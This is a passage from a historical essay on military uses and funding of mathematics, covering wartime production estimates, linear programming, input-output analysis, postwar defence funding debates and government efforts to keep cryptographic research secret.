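The method failed when the sample was not random or the serial numbers did not correspond to finished weapons. Field teams neglected assault guns (one collector was known for favouring Panther tanks), and the analysts underestimated 1942 production of these guns by 71 per cent. For V-1 flying bombs, they used component numbers to estimate that Germany had made 18,000 in June and July 1944. It had probably made no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal was delaying final assembly. The first V-2 estimate missed most of the rockets because the experimental ones were numbered separately. Later V-2 estimates were never more than 17 per cent out.

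American officers wanted economic intelligence in peacetime too. A 1948 U.S. Naval Institute article argued that the next war would leave no time to mobilise and called for advance knowledge of "the economic war potential of all countries of the world".

### Linear programming

A government also has to decide how to use what it has. In both world wars, the Allies were short of merchant ships, and some ships had to sail empty from ports that received more cargo than they sent. A wartime authority might have ten empty ships, six in Lisbon and four in Athens, and need five in New York and five in Bombay. The voyages take these numbers of days (the figures are invented):

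| From | To New York | To Bombay |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 12 | 22 |
| Athens | 19 | 15 |

If *x* ships go from Lisbon to New York, then 6 − *x* must go from Lisbon to Bombay, 5 − *x* from Athens to New York, and *x* − 1 from Athens to Bombay. The total comes to 212 − 14*x* ship-days. No route can have a negative number of ships, so *x* lies between 1 and 5. The best choice is 5, which takes 142 ship-days, and the worst is 1, which takes 198.

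This is a linear programme because the total to minimise and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. The best plan here is at one end of the permitted range. With more routes, the permitted plans form a many-sided solid in many dimensions, and one of its corners is always a best plan. But there may be too many corners to check. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, gives the example of assigning 70 people to 70 jobs, which can be done in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

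George Dantzig's simplex method moves from one corner to a better one until no neighbouring corner is an improvement. In the shipping example it works like this:

1. Start at a corner, say the worst plan. Lisbon sends one ship to New York and five to Bombay, and Athens sends four to New York.
2. Give a ship in each port a price, in ship-days, so that every route in use breaks even. If the price in Lisbon is 0, it is 12 in New York, 22 in Bombay and 12 − 19 = −7 in Athens.
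3. Look for an unused route that would make a profit. Sailing from Athens to Bombay takes 15 days but raises a ship's price by 29, a profit of 14.
4. Move as many ships as possible to that route and adjust the others to match. Four ships can move, which saves 56 ship-days and brings the total down to 142.
5. Work out the prices again. Athens is now at 7, and the unused route from Athens to New York would make a loss of 14. No route makes a profit, so the plan is the best possible.

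The solid has no dents, so the method cannot get stuck at a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best. The prices are also useful to an official choosing where to unload a cargo. At the best plan, a ship in Athens is worth seven ship-days more than one in Lisbon.

### Kantorovich, Koopmans and Dantzig

Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, reached most of these ideas first. In his autobiographical note for the Nobel Prize, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, he recalls that a plywood trust consulted him in 1938 about how to distribute raw materials among its machines. He saw that sowing crops, cutting steel and routing freight led to the same mathematics, and published a booklet on it in 1939. During the war he taught at a school for naval engineers and wrote the first version of a book on the whole economy.

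*L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (Vershik, 2007), a memoir by a former student, describes official accusations and threats that kept Kantorovich's economic work out of open discussion until 1956, even though a planned economy would seem ideally suited to using it. The objection was to the prices his method produced, which gave a value to land and equipment as well as to labour and so contradicted the Marxist doctrine that value comes from labour. Kantorovich called these prices "objectively determined valuations", and Vershik remarks that Marxists had no defence against the word "objectively". Factories also had reason to resist, because better ways of cutting material left less scrap and some workers earned a bonus for collecting it.

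In 1942 Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch physicist who had become an economist, joined the British Merchant Shipping Mission in Washington as a statistician. Scarf (1995), in *Tjalling Charles Koopmans*, describes the job as interesting but routine, and Koopmans found time to study how a change on one shipping route affects all the others. Koopmans (1949), in *Optimum Utilization of the Transportation System*, explained the effect with a railway that carries five trainloads a day from A to B and three back. An extra load from A to B requires a whole extra round trip, but an extra load from B to A takes only the time for loading and unloading, because a train would otherwise have made that journey empty. He then found the best routes for the world's empty ships, using trade figures from 1925 because he had none from the war.

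Dantzig spent the war in the Combat Analysis Branch of the US Army Air Force, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024). In 1946 colleagues at the Pentagon, hoping to keep him from taking an academic job, challenged him to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, he compared running the wartime air force to running a national economy. Planners had no explicit goal to maximise, and chose between plans by ground rules from senior officers. Dantzig's main innovation was to write the goal as a formula. He visited Koopmans in June 1947, expecting economists to have a way to solve such problems. They had none, so he devised the simplex method that summer. The word "programming" came from the military, which called its plans programs.

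That June the Air Force also set up a task force on high-speed planning, later named Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimal Programs). INFORMS (2005), the professional society for operational research, lists Dantzig as one of the project's chief mathematicians until 1952, when he moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. When Dantzig presented his method to economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that the world is not linear. John von Neumann replied that people should use the method only if their problem fitted its assumptions. Dantzig later conceded that the world is not linear, but pointed out that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relationships planners meet.

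Soviet officers learned about linear programming from American books, which they got through special channels before civilians could. In 1957 Vershik, who worked at the navy's computer centre, arranged for Kantorovich to lecture there. The officers had trouble believing that a Soviet mathematician had developed the method first. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics. The *Award ceremony speech* credits Kantorovich with a strong influence on the Soviet economic debate, but Vershik thinks that the state never treated him as its principal expert and that the Soviet system could not have absorbed his reforms anyway.

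### Input-output tables and bombing targets

Dantzig had started from the work of Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born economist at Harvard, who recorded how much each industry buys from every other in an input-output table. If each dollar of steel takes 40 cents of coal to make, and each dollar of coal takes 10 cents of steel, then an army order for $100 million of steel requires $40 million of coal. Mining that coal takes $4 million of steel, which takes another $1.6 million of coal, and so on. The totals come to about $104.2 million of steel and $41.7 million of coal. Economists can calculate such totals for the whole economy at once by inverting a matrix built from the table.

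Such a table can show whether a country has enough steel, coal and electricity for a planned rearmament. After the war the US Bureau of Labor Statistics built a much larger one from data for 1947. The Bureau says the table was meant mainly to improve analysis of industrial mobilisation, and that the Air Force, the National Security Resources Board and the Department of Labor jointly funded it. It covered 190 industries and drew on about 450 detailed studies, according to Moore's *A Survey of Current Interindustry Models*, written at RAND. *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001) reports that inverting one 1947 table was an early task for the UNIVAC computer, which engineers were still assembling. Defense Department funding ended in 1953 and the work stopped the next year. But the tables had also proved useful for checking official national income figures, and Kohli argues in *Wassily Leontief and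 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1941‐54* that this civilian use led the Budget Bureau to make them a regular product.

The same reasoning can help an air force choose what to bomb. Limn's *The Bombing Encyclopedia of the World* describes how American analysts traced inputs and outputs through an enemy's industries. They asked how large the enemy's reserves were, how long the loss of a factory would take to affect the front, and whether another product could replace the missing one. A basic input-output table omits these factors. It assumes that each product requires fixed proportions of inputs and that there are no stocks, so it overstates the damage from losing one input. In 1943 American bombers attacked the German ball-bearing industry and suffered heavy losses. Germany drew on stocks, imported bearings and redesigned machines to use fewer, and investigators later found no measurable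 effect on its arms production.

Railways provide the clearest case of one problem with both civilian and military uses. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, describes how the Soviet planner A. N. Tolstoi worked out in 1930 the cheapest way to send freight from 10 sources to 68 destinations. Modern software confirms that his plan was the best possible. In 1955 T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross studied the railways of the western Soviet Union and eastern Europe in a secret RAND report for the US Air Force, to find out which lines to destroy. Their model had 44 districts and 105 links. They found a way to move 163,000 tons into eastern Europe, and a set of links, which they labelled "the bottleneck", that every route had to cross and that could carry 163,000 tons in all. Since the two figures were equal, no plan could move more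 freight and no set of links with less total capacity would cut the network.

Harris and Ross used a simpler technique than the simplex method, one whose inventor said a ten-year-old could learn it in a few minutes. They thought the simplex method was cumbersome and doubted that their data were accurate enough to justify it.

### Why prices and quantities do not reveal demand

A government that wants to tax fuel or block an enemy's oil exports needs to know how buyers and sellers will respond to the change in price. Records of past prices and quantities can be a badly misleading guide to that response, because each observation depends on both supply and demand.

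Let buyers want 100 − 2*P* units of a good at price *P*, and let sellers offer 10 + *P*. The two are equal at a price of 30, with 40 units sold. The next observation depends on what changes:

| What changes | New price | New quantity | Change in quantity per unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply falls by 15 units | 35 | 30 | −2, the true demand response |
| Demand rises by 15 units | 35 | 45 | +1, the true supply response |
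| Both | 40 | 35 | −0.5, which is neither |

An analyst who saw only the prices and quantities in the last row might mistake −0.5 for the response of demand. Even with the correct figure for supply, the analyst would then predict that an embargo on 15 units would raise the price by 10, when the true rise is 5. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, which is an example of the identification problem.

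In the 1940s, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo showed that economists should treat all the equations as one system with random disturbances, then look for the values that make the observed data most probable. As Scarf explains, the results can differ a great deal from those of fitting each equation separately. Koopmans, with Herman Rubin and Roy Leipnik, then worked out exactly when the data can determine the values. In a simple market, the economist needs something that shifts only one of the supply and demand curves. If drought reduces the supply of wheat but not people's appetite for bread, comparing dry years with normal ones reveals the demand curve.

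Koopmans did this work at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, which the investment adviser Alfred Cowles had founded in 1932, at first to put investment decisions on a rational basis. Scarf knows of no other privately funded institution that has changed a discipline as much. Military support became important a little later, when the commission turned to planning and decision-making. Air Force staff, including Dantzig, contributed to its 1949 conference on linear programming, and by the early 1950s RAND and the US Office of Naval Research were paying for part of its research. RAND also employed economists directly, including Kenneth Arrow in the late 1940s. A colleague there asked him how game theory could treat a nation as a single player with consistent aims. Arrow's answer grew into a theorem that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, which is now a foundation of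 the theory of democracy.

### Sanctions and interest rates

Central banks face the identification problem whenever they set interest rates. They tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together, and a careless analyst could conclude that higher rates cause inflation. Economists therefore look for rate changes that were not a response to expected inflation.

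Sanctions raise similar questions. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann, Benjamin Moll and other economists estimated what Germany would lose if it suddenly stopped importing Russian energy. They used a descendant of Leontief's model that lets firms replace one input with another, and put the loss at between 0.5 and 3 per cent of national output. Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. Russia itself had cut off most of the gas by September, and Germany avoided the deep recession that many in industry had feared. This supports the economists' estimate, although the cut was gradual and Germany had time to fill its gas stores.

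### Is econometrics dual-use in the way that cryptanalysis is?

Econometrics has civilian and military uses, some protective and some harmful, but it causes harm less directly than cryptanalysis does. Anyone who runs the program that broke SIKE on a recorded conversation can read that conversation at once. An estimate of a demand curve harms nobody until officials use it to design an embargo, and they may misread or ignore it, as Scholz did.

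Secrecy about methods also matters less than in cryptography. A government that learns its cipher is broken can replace it, but it cannot quickly replace its railways or stop needing imported machine parts. The RAND mathematicians L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson published their work on network flows in 1956, while the report by Harris and Ross remained secret until 1999, when the Pentagon declassified it at Schrijver's request. The report relied on secret CIA studies of the railways and showed where American bombers might strike. Governments tend to protect economic data more than economic theory. Russia, for example, stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022.

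Serial-number analysis is closer to codebreaking, because an army that knows about it can defeat it by numbering its tanks at random. Germany replaced manufacturers' names with three-letter codes after 1940, but Ruggles and Brodie report that Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old plates, stamped the code on them and left the serial numbers in order. The method remained useful after it was published in 1947. In the 1980s Israel classified its production of Merkava tanks, but Americans who visited the production line could estimate it from the serial numbers they saw.

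## How has military money shaped mathematics since 1945?

American mathematicians did much of their war work at universities, under government contract. Wald's group at Columbia, for instance, worked for the government's Applied Mathematics Panel. The panel closed soon after the war, but contract funding continued. In 1946 Congress set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) to pay for basic science, and Mina Rees, who had been the panel chairman's assistant, took charge of its mathematics programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder, followed in 1950, and the Army and the Air Force opened research offices at about the same time.

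The military offices could be relaxed. In about 1960 the topologist Morris Hirsch travelled to Germany on a military fellowship, carrying thirty copies of an order to go to Bonn and discuss topology with a professor there. One copy served as his air ticket. Hirsch told this story at a panel discussion in Berkeley in August 1986, later published as *Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (Browder, Chandra and colleagues, 1987).

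From 1956 the Army also paid for a Mathematics Research Center at the University of Wisconsin, which Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup believe passed military problems to other mathematicians, as Süss had planned for Oberwolfach. Davis (1987), in *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, remembers the centre as a convenient source of a semester's pay and says that many visitors did not do an hour of weapons-related work. Davis was a long-time opponent of militarism and had no reason to play down the Army's influence. Both accounts may be right, if the permanent staff advised the Army and the visitors chose their own work. In August 1970 opponents of the Vietnam War bombed the centre's building and killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the centre.

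### The codebreakers as employers

Intelligence agencies wanted mathematicians to work on secret problems, and could not get this work through ordinary research grants. In the late 1950s the NSA turned to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that did research for the Defense Department. IDA opened a centre in Princeton where academics could work on codes without becoming civil servants. It paid them well and let them spend about half their time on their own mathematics. James Simons, who worked there from 1964 to 1968, used that time to write an influential paper on minimal surfaces, the higher-dimensional relatives of soap films. IDA dismissed him after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War.

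Some of the centre's work appeared in open journals. In the late 1960s Leonard Baum and colleagues studied what are now called hidden Markov models, in which a chain moves at random between states that an observer cannot see, and each state produces a symbol that the observer can see. Their method estimates the chain's probabilities from the symbols alone. It starts with a guess, calculates how likely the chain was to be in each state at each moment, and uses the results to revise the guess. Each revision makes the observed symbols at least as probable as the previous guess did. A cipher machine also has hidden states and visible output, so a codebreaking problem may well have prompted the work. Engineers later used the method to recognise speech, and biologists used it to find genes.

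The NSA also gives grants to universities, and the American Mathematical Society reviews the applications. *Breach of Trust* (Bohannon, 2015) reports that the agency planned to spend $4 million that year on research grants, student internships, sabbaticals and conferences, while other federal agencies gave mathematicians more than $400 million. The NSA's share, about one per cent, is too small to have much influence on the direction of mathematics as a whole. It matters more in a few areas, such as number theory and probability, where David Vogan, then the society's president, called it "not a trivial amount of money". More than 500 papers published in 2013 acknowledged NSA support. Vogan and others wanted the society to rethink its ties with the agency after Snowden's leaks, but the society took no action.

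The familiar claim that the NSA employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States cannot be checked. The agency has tens of thousands of staff, but Bohannon found no way to verify how many are mathematicians. Its budget is also classified, and estimates range from $8 billion to $25 billion. The claim is plausible given the agency's work, but whether it is true also depends on whether, say, a software engineer with a mathematics degree counts as a mathematician.

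Britain's GCHQ has roughly 7,000 staff but likewise does not publish a separate figure for mathematicians. In 2005 it and the University of Bristol founded the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, named after Hans Heilbronn, a number theorist who found refuge at Bristol after leaving Nazi Germany. Under an arrangement much like the one at Princeton, the institute's research fellows split their time equally between GCHQ's classified problems and their own research, which they can publish.

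### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take responsibility for long-term basic research.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government spending for Congress, examined the results the following year. According to the GAO's report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the armed services reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. The Army dropped 17 mathematics projects and the Air Force 10. The auditors looked closely at three of the Army's.

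| Subject | Years of Army support | Total cost | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann surfaces | 16 | about $289,000 | Five Army laboratories accepted the project but saw no direct use for it |
| Riemann spaces | 15 | about $343,000 | The Army renewed it eight times with no sign that anyone had considered its relevance |
| Algebraic topology | 10 | about $214,000 | None of the laboratories consulted thought the work significant to the Army |

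Officials had chosen these projects largely because the mathematicians were well regarded and the National Academy of Sciences favoured the work. The files are good evidence of how free some pure mathematicians had been, because the auditors were looking for military relevance and had every reason to report any they found.

Nobody had told the services how to apply the new test. The Army's field offices disqualified 28 projects with current funding, but its headquarters reinstated 14 of them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, decided that all its projects qualified. The immediate loss was small, since the disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of the $379 million available for research in the 1970 fiscal year, about 2 per cent. The NSF asked for a larger budget so that it could take over some of the better disqualified projects. From the following year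 the law required only a "potential" relationship to a military function.

Military funding for universities nevertheless fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered, according to *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026). The paper attributes the decline to political pressure, including the amendment. The historian Alma Steingart, in Columbia Magazine's *A Brief History of Science Funding*, also points to a weak economy and to members of Congress who wanted research with an obvious benefit. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. *Retreating from Science* covers all the sciences together, and mathematics may have suffered less than physics or engineering because it relied more on the NSF.

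The amendment also changed the paperwork. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* describes brochures in which defence agencies told professors what to include in a research proposal. The agencies did not ask about military relevance in any of these brochures, and officials judged it from separate descriptions of the projects. A mathematician could therefore hold a military grant without having to explain how the military might use the work.

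### Thurston's case against military money

The argument returned in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan greatly increased military spending. In 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to shoot down nuclear missiles. DARPA also began to fund mathematics, at first jointly with the CIA. It favoured a short list of subjects, including dynamical systems (the study of how things change over time under fixed rules), data compression and neural networks. Davis recounts that the funders barred specialists without DARPA grants from one meeting on dynamical systems in New York. The meeting looked like an ordinary scientific workshop, but the funders regarded it as a briefing on how researchers would spend the funding.

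Figures that the mathematician Michael Shub presented to the Berkeley forum show that defence agencies' share of federal money for academic mathematics rose only slightly, from about 38 per cent in 1982 to about 40 per cent in 1986. But in the last of those years their contribution rose by almost a third, from $32.3 million to $42.4 million, while the NSF's rose by less than a tenth. These figures exclude SDI.

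In October 1986 William Thurston, a Princeton topologist who had won the Fields Medal, sent a long letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. *Military Funding in Mathematics* argued that military agencies supported too narrow a range of mathematics. An Army Research Office official had described the aims of its programme as "shock, blast, and penetration". Thurston thought the National Science Foundation got far more ideas for a similar amount of money because it let mathematicians follow connections between distant parts of the subject. He also objected that military programme directors often made decisions with little outside advice, which tempted applicants to tell them what they wanted to hear.

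Large grants could also cause trouble within a department. If the department shared the money among its students, some would have to accept military support or leave. If it did not, students of professors who refused such grants would be worse off, and those professors would find it harder to attract students. Many of the grants excluded foreign students.

Thurston thought the most valuable technical thing the military bought was "access to the intellect and intellectual environment of the researchers", rather than theorems. He had recently spent time with computer scientists and found that his way of thinking was more useful to them than his results. He thought military money also bought prestige, since a famous mathematician's name could help sell a much larger weapons programme to Congress, and made critics less likely to speak out. A senior Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, had said publicly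 that he would like to cut off scientists who took the department's money and criticised it.

Thurston wanted funding from civilian agencies to replace military funding in universities, but he left it to each mathematician to decide whether to accept a grant. Some had already refused. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a news article from October 1985, reported that 25 of the 42 mathematics faculty at one leading university had signed a pledge not to take SDI money.

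### The replies

Speakers at the Berkeley forum had debated most of Thurston's points two months before he sent his letter. William Browder, another Princeton topologist, argued that mathematics had lost so much support over twenty years that the Defense Department would have to play a major part in any recovery. The NSF was turning away productive people. Browder said that military grants were more generous and flexible, and that nobody had imposed prior review on mathematicians who held them. In his view, mathematicians should accept money from any agency that would fund, without conditions, the research they wanted to do.

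Jagdish Chandra, who directed mathematics at the Army Research Office, told the forum that his office responded to mathematicians' own proposals and never directed anyone to solve a particular problem. Referees saw the proposals without the applicants' names, and the programme managers did not choose the referees. He challenged the audience to name any mathematician whom his office had stopped from publishing or working with a foreign colleague. Chandra was defending his own programme, but Hirsch, who opposed military funding, agreed that it had done mathematics no harm so far, though he feared what would happen once departments depended on it.

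DARPA was harder to defend on these grounds because it did not use peer review. Robert Williams of Northwestern University, one of its first grant holders in mathematics, said this had stunned him. He later came to think that having more than one way of choosing projects might be healthy, since peer review tends to be conservative.

Shub doubted that military grants would increase total funding for mathematics for long, because he expected officials to watch the total and let civilian funding shrink as military funding grew. His figures do not show this yet. The NSF's spending on mathematics rose by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1986, although it might have risen faster without the military money. Shub's better evidence came from computer science, where the Defense Department's share of federal funding rose from 30 per cent in 1976 to 53 per cent in 1985, while the NSF's fell from 61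 to 37 per cent.

### The vote of 1988

Thurston, Shub and six others proposed two motions to the American Mathematical Society, and more than 400 mathematicians co-sponsored them. One would commit the society to not supporting the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and the other would have its representatives work to increase the non-military share of funding. Neither motion required individual members to refuse grants.

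The American Mathematical Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) record a milder proposal, under which the society would neither encourage nor actively facilitate research for SDI. The society's governing Council voted 17 to 12 to send the proposal back to a committee. At the same meeting, the Council confirmed the NSA as a corporate member. Two days later, a general meeting of members debated the two original motions but could not take a final decision because the society had not notified the whole membership.

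In April the Council ordered a referendum of all members for January 1988. In August it settled the wording and added three less controversial motions about how federal agencies should fund research. The American Mathematical Society's *August 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) show that its executive committee wanted to attach a statement opposing the SDI motion, arguing that the society should speak only on matters where mathematicians had special knowledge. The Council left the statement out. It also replaced a complaint about "increasing militarization" with one about the "large proportion" of military funding, which fitted Shub's figures better.

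Members voted in early 1988. The American Mathematical Society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988) give the results.

| Motion | Approve | Do not approve | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Give no support to SDI | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| II. Work for a larger share of non-military funding | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| III. Fund more individual researchers | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| IV. Fund a balanced proportion of basic research | 90% | 4% | 5% |
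| V. Invite proposals openly and use expert reviewers | 88% | 4% | 8% |

Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that the society received 7,075 ballots, nearly twice as many as in a normal election for its officers. But it had about 20,000 members, so only about one in five voted against SDI. The much larger majority for the second motion suggests that many members who were unwilling to condemn a weapons programme still thought mathematics relied too heavily on the military.

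The vote had little visible effect on funding. Browder, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, reported on the vote in the society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991). The society's officers had stayed out of SDI and lobbied for a larger NSF budget. But different committees of Congress controlled military and civilian research, and a 1990 budget agreement barred Congress for several years from moving defence savings to other purposes. Relations with military programme officers had cooled, because some of them felt that mathematicians did not appreciate their work. A substantial number of members, mostly applied mathematicians, had resigned in protest at the second motion. Senior NSF officials were baffled that the society seemed to be rejecting military help and expecting the NSF to carry the whole burden.

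### Did the money change the mathematics?

Historians have debated this question mainly in relation to physics. In 1987 Paul Forman claimed that military money had turned American physicists towards the techniques and devices that the armed forces wanted, though the physicists believed they were free. Daniel Kevles replied that physics has no natural course from which money could have diverted it. The same difficulty applies to mathematics, because nobody knows what American mathematicians would have studied if the NSF had paid for everything.

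In pure mathematics, the evidence suggests that funders rarely told people what to prove. The Army's files on Riemann surfaces and topology and Hirsch's orders to go to Bonn are both hard to reconcile with close direction. But a funder can also change a subject by choosing whom to support. The NSF had refused Northwestern $25,000 for a special year on dynamical systems. DARPA then gave Williams and a colleague roughly $200,000 over three years, including about $80,000 for a computer. Williams already worked on dynamical systems, so the grant did not change his interests, but it gave the field more money than civilian reviewers had been able to offer. Hirsch thought that applicants would also begin to steer their own research by wondering whether it might help to track missiles.

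Military funders steered research much more where one agency dominated. Richard Karp, a computer scientist who chaired the Berkeley forum, said that DARPA could make or break a computer science department. He credited it with great advances in computer networks and chip design, but recalled that its speech-understanding projects ended abruptly when they missed their targets. Browder, who favoured military funding, accepted that it covered a narrower range of mathematics than NSF funding did, and that since the early 1960s most of it had gone to applied mathematics and neighbouring fields. Linear programming had likewise developed around the Air Force's planning problems.

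Better evidence supports Thurston's view that the military was buying access to people. IDA and the Heilbronn Institute let mathematicians spend half their time on unrelated research, which they would hardly have done unless they valued the people more than any particular theorem. The NSA's head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that the agency was more likely to hire students if it got to know them early. The agency has since placed representatives on dozens of campuses.

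The cuts of the 1970s give a rough idea of what the Defense Department had been getting for its money. Gross and colleagues find that fewer people with new doctorates went to work in the defence industry after the cuts. In the most affected areas of defence technology, the number of patents that drew on science rose at first, perhaps because some scientists left universities and took their knowledge to industry, but fell in the long run. Even when the department funded research it had no plans to use, it was apparently paying for a supply of trained people.

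## Can a government keep mathematics secret?

Most of the mathematics the armed forces paid for after 1945 appeared in open journals, and the sponsors rarely minded. Codebreaking agencies have more to lose from publication, because foreign governments replace ciphers they know are broken. Since 1970 Britain and the United States have repeatedly tried to keep cryptographic mathematics secret, or at least to slow its spread abroad.

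### GCHQ's early discovery

In the late 1960s British forces expected to need far more secret keys than they could easily distribute. James Ellis, who worked on communications security at GCHQ, wondered whether people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He found a hint in an American wartime report on telephone security, which suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. In January 1970 Ellis showed that a digital version was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to build one.

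Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory at Cambridge, joined GCHQ in September 1973 and had an answer by November. His scheme was RSA with a simpler public key. With the primes 61 and 53, Alice would publish only their product, 3,233. Bob would raise his message to the power 3,233 instead of 17, modulo 3,233, so his 65 would become 1,869. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a method very similar to the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

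GCHQ classified all this work, and the three men kept quiet. The agency apparently did not use the methods at the time, partly because computers were too slow. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis had it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman announced RSA in April 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks's work.

GCHQ kept its own work on public-key cryptography secret for another twenty years. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, official disclosure came only in 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ did not release Ellis's original papers until 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public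 key cryptography*. Secrecy may have kept public-key methods from foreign governments for a few years, but it also left Britain without patents and, until 1997, without credit.

### The letter to the engineers

For about three decades after the Second World War, the NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptographic research. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), giving only his home address. He warned that presenting several papers on the new cryptography at the IEEE's upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports.

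The IEEE went ahead with the conference. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that some graduate students let their supervisors present their papers to make sure they had their universities' legal backing. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, writes that Rivest stopped sending out copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, then resumed. The government prosecuted nobody, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

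Meyer had nevertheless identified a real problem with the law. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations required a licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, which included cryptographic devices and "technical data" about them. Pierce (1984) complains in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that it is hard to say what this term did not cover. One court remarked that the term could include the basic principles of the diesel engine, because army trucks have diesel engines. Disclosing technical data to a foreigner counted as export, so even publishing a paper at home might require a licence.

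In May 1978 lawyers at the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional when applied to private scientists' cryptographic ideas. The rules imposed a "prior restraint", meaning that people needed official permission before speaking. The lawyers thought that reviewing papers before publication might be lawful if the review had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. The government did not disclose the opinion until a House subcommittee made it public in February 1980.

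### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government had firmer control over anyone who applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 such orders in forty years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945.

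George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device to protect data in computers. In April 1978 a secrecy order forbade him to discuss it with anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Davida could hardly have complied, since the departmental secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and several students overheard the telephone call in which he learned of the order. Newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order eight weeks after it arrived.

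At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two partners planned to sell. The order lasted nearly six months. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, had approved this order himself after his staff disagreed about it, because he believed that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". He later said the publicity had helped Nicolai market the device.

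Other orders lasted much longer. In 1980 the NSA had seven in force, and six covered cipher inventions from the 1930s, including four by William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of the time. Inman testified that this "brilliant work" still needed protection. Friedman applied for one of the patents in July 1933, and the Patent Office issued it in 2000.

The government built and guarded the machines in these designs, but Friedman's mathematics was harder to contain. His 1922 paper *The Index of Coincidence* dealt with how often letters match when two texts are lined up, the statistic that Bletchley Park later used against naval Enigma. The paper had circulated freely for more than thirty years when, according to accounts that the House committee cites, the NSA classified it in the late 1950s. In 1974 the Library of Congress put it on microfilm for its reading room, as part of a programme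 to preserve fragile books.

### Grants and voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence who funded cryptography research. In 1975 a mathematician or computer scientist who worked with the agency told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that only the NSA could legally fund it. The NSF's lawyers found no law to that effect. Two NSA officials made a similar claim in April 1977, and when the NSF disputed it, they said they would have to get a law passed. Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme director, agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals, but he would not accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

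In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman telephoned the next day to say the NSA wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency might classify his results. The NSF approved his grant that December, but required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT thought this wording conflicted with its policy and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant.

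Inman had meanwhile broken with the NSA's policy of public silence. In an interview in October 1978 and a speech the following January, he argued that academics might duplicate the agency's codebreaking successes and so prompt foreign governments to improve their ciphers, or might stumble on principles used in American codes. He indicated that he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. For cryptography he proposed narrower powers that would cover only a core of critical information, place the burden of proof on the government and include a right to judicial review.

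Even the Atomic Energy Act could not always keep information secret. In March 1979 a court used it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. About six months later the government abandoned the case because similar information had appeared elsewhere.

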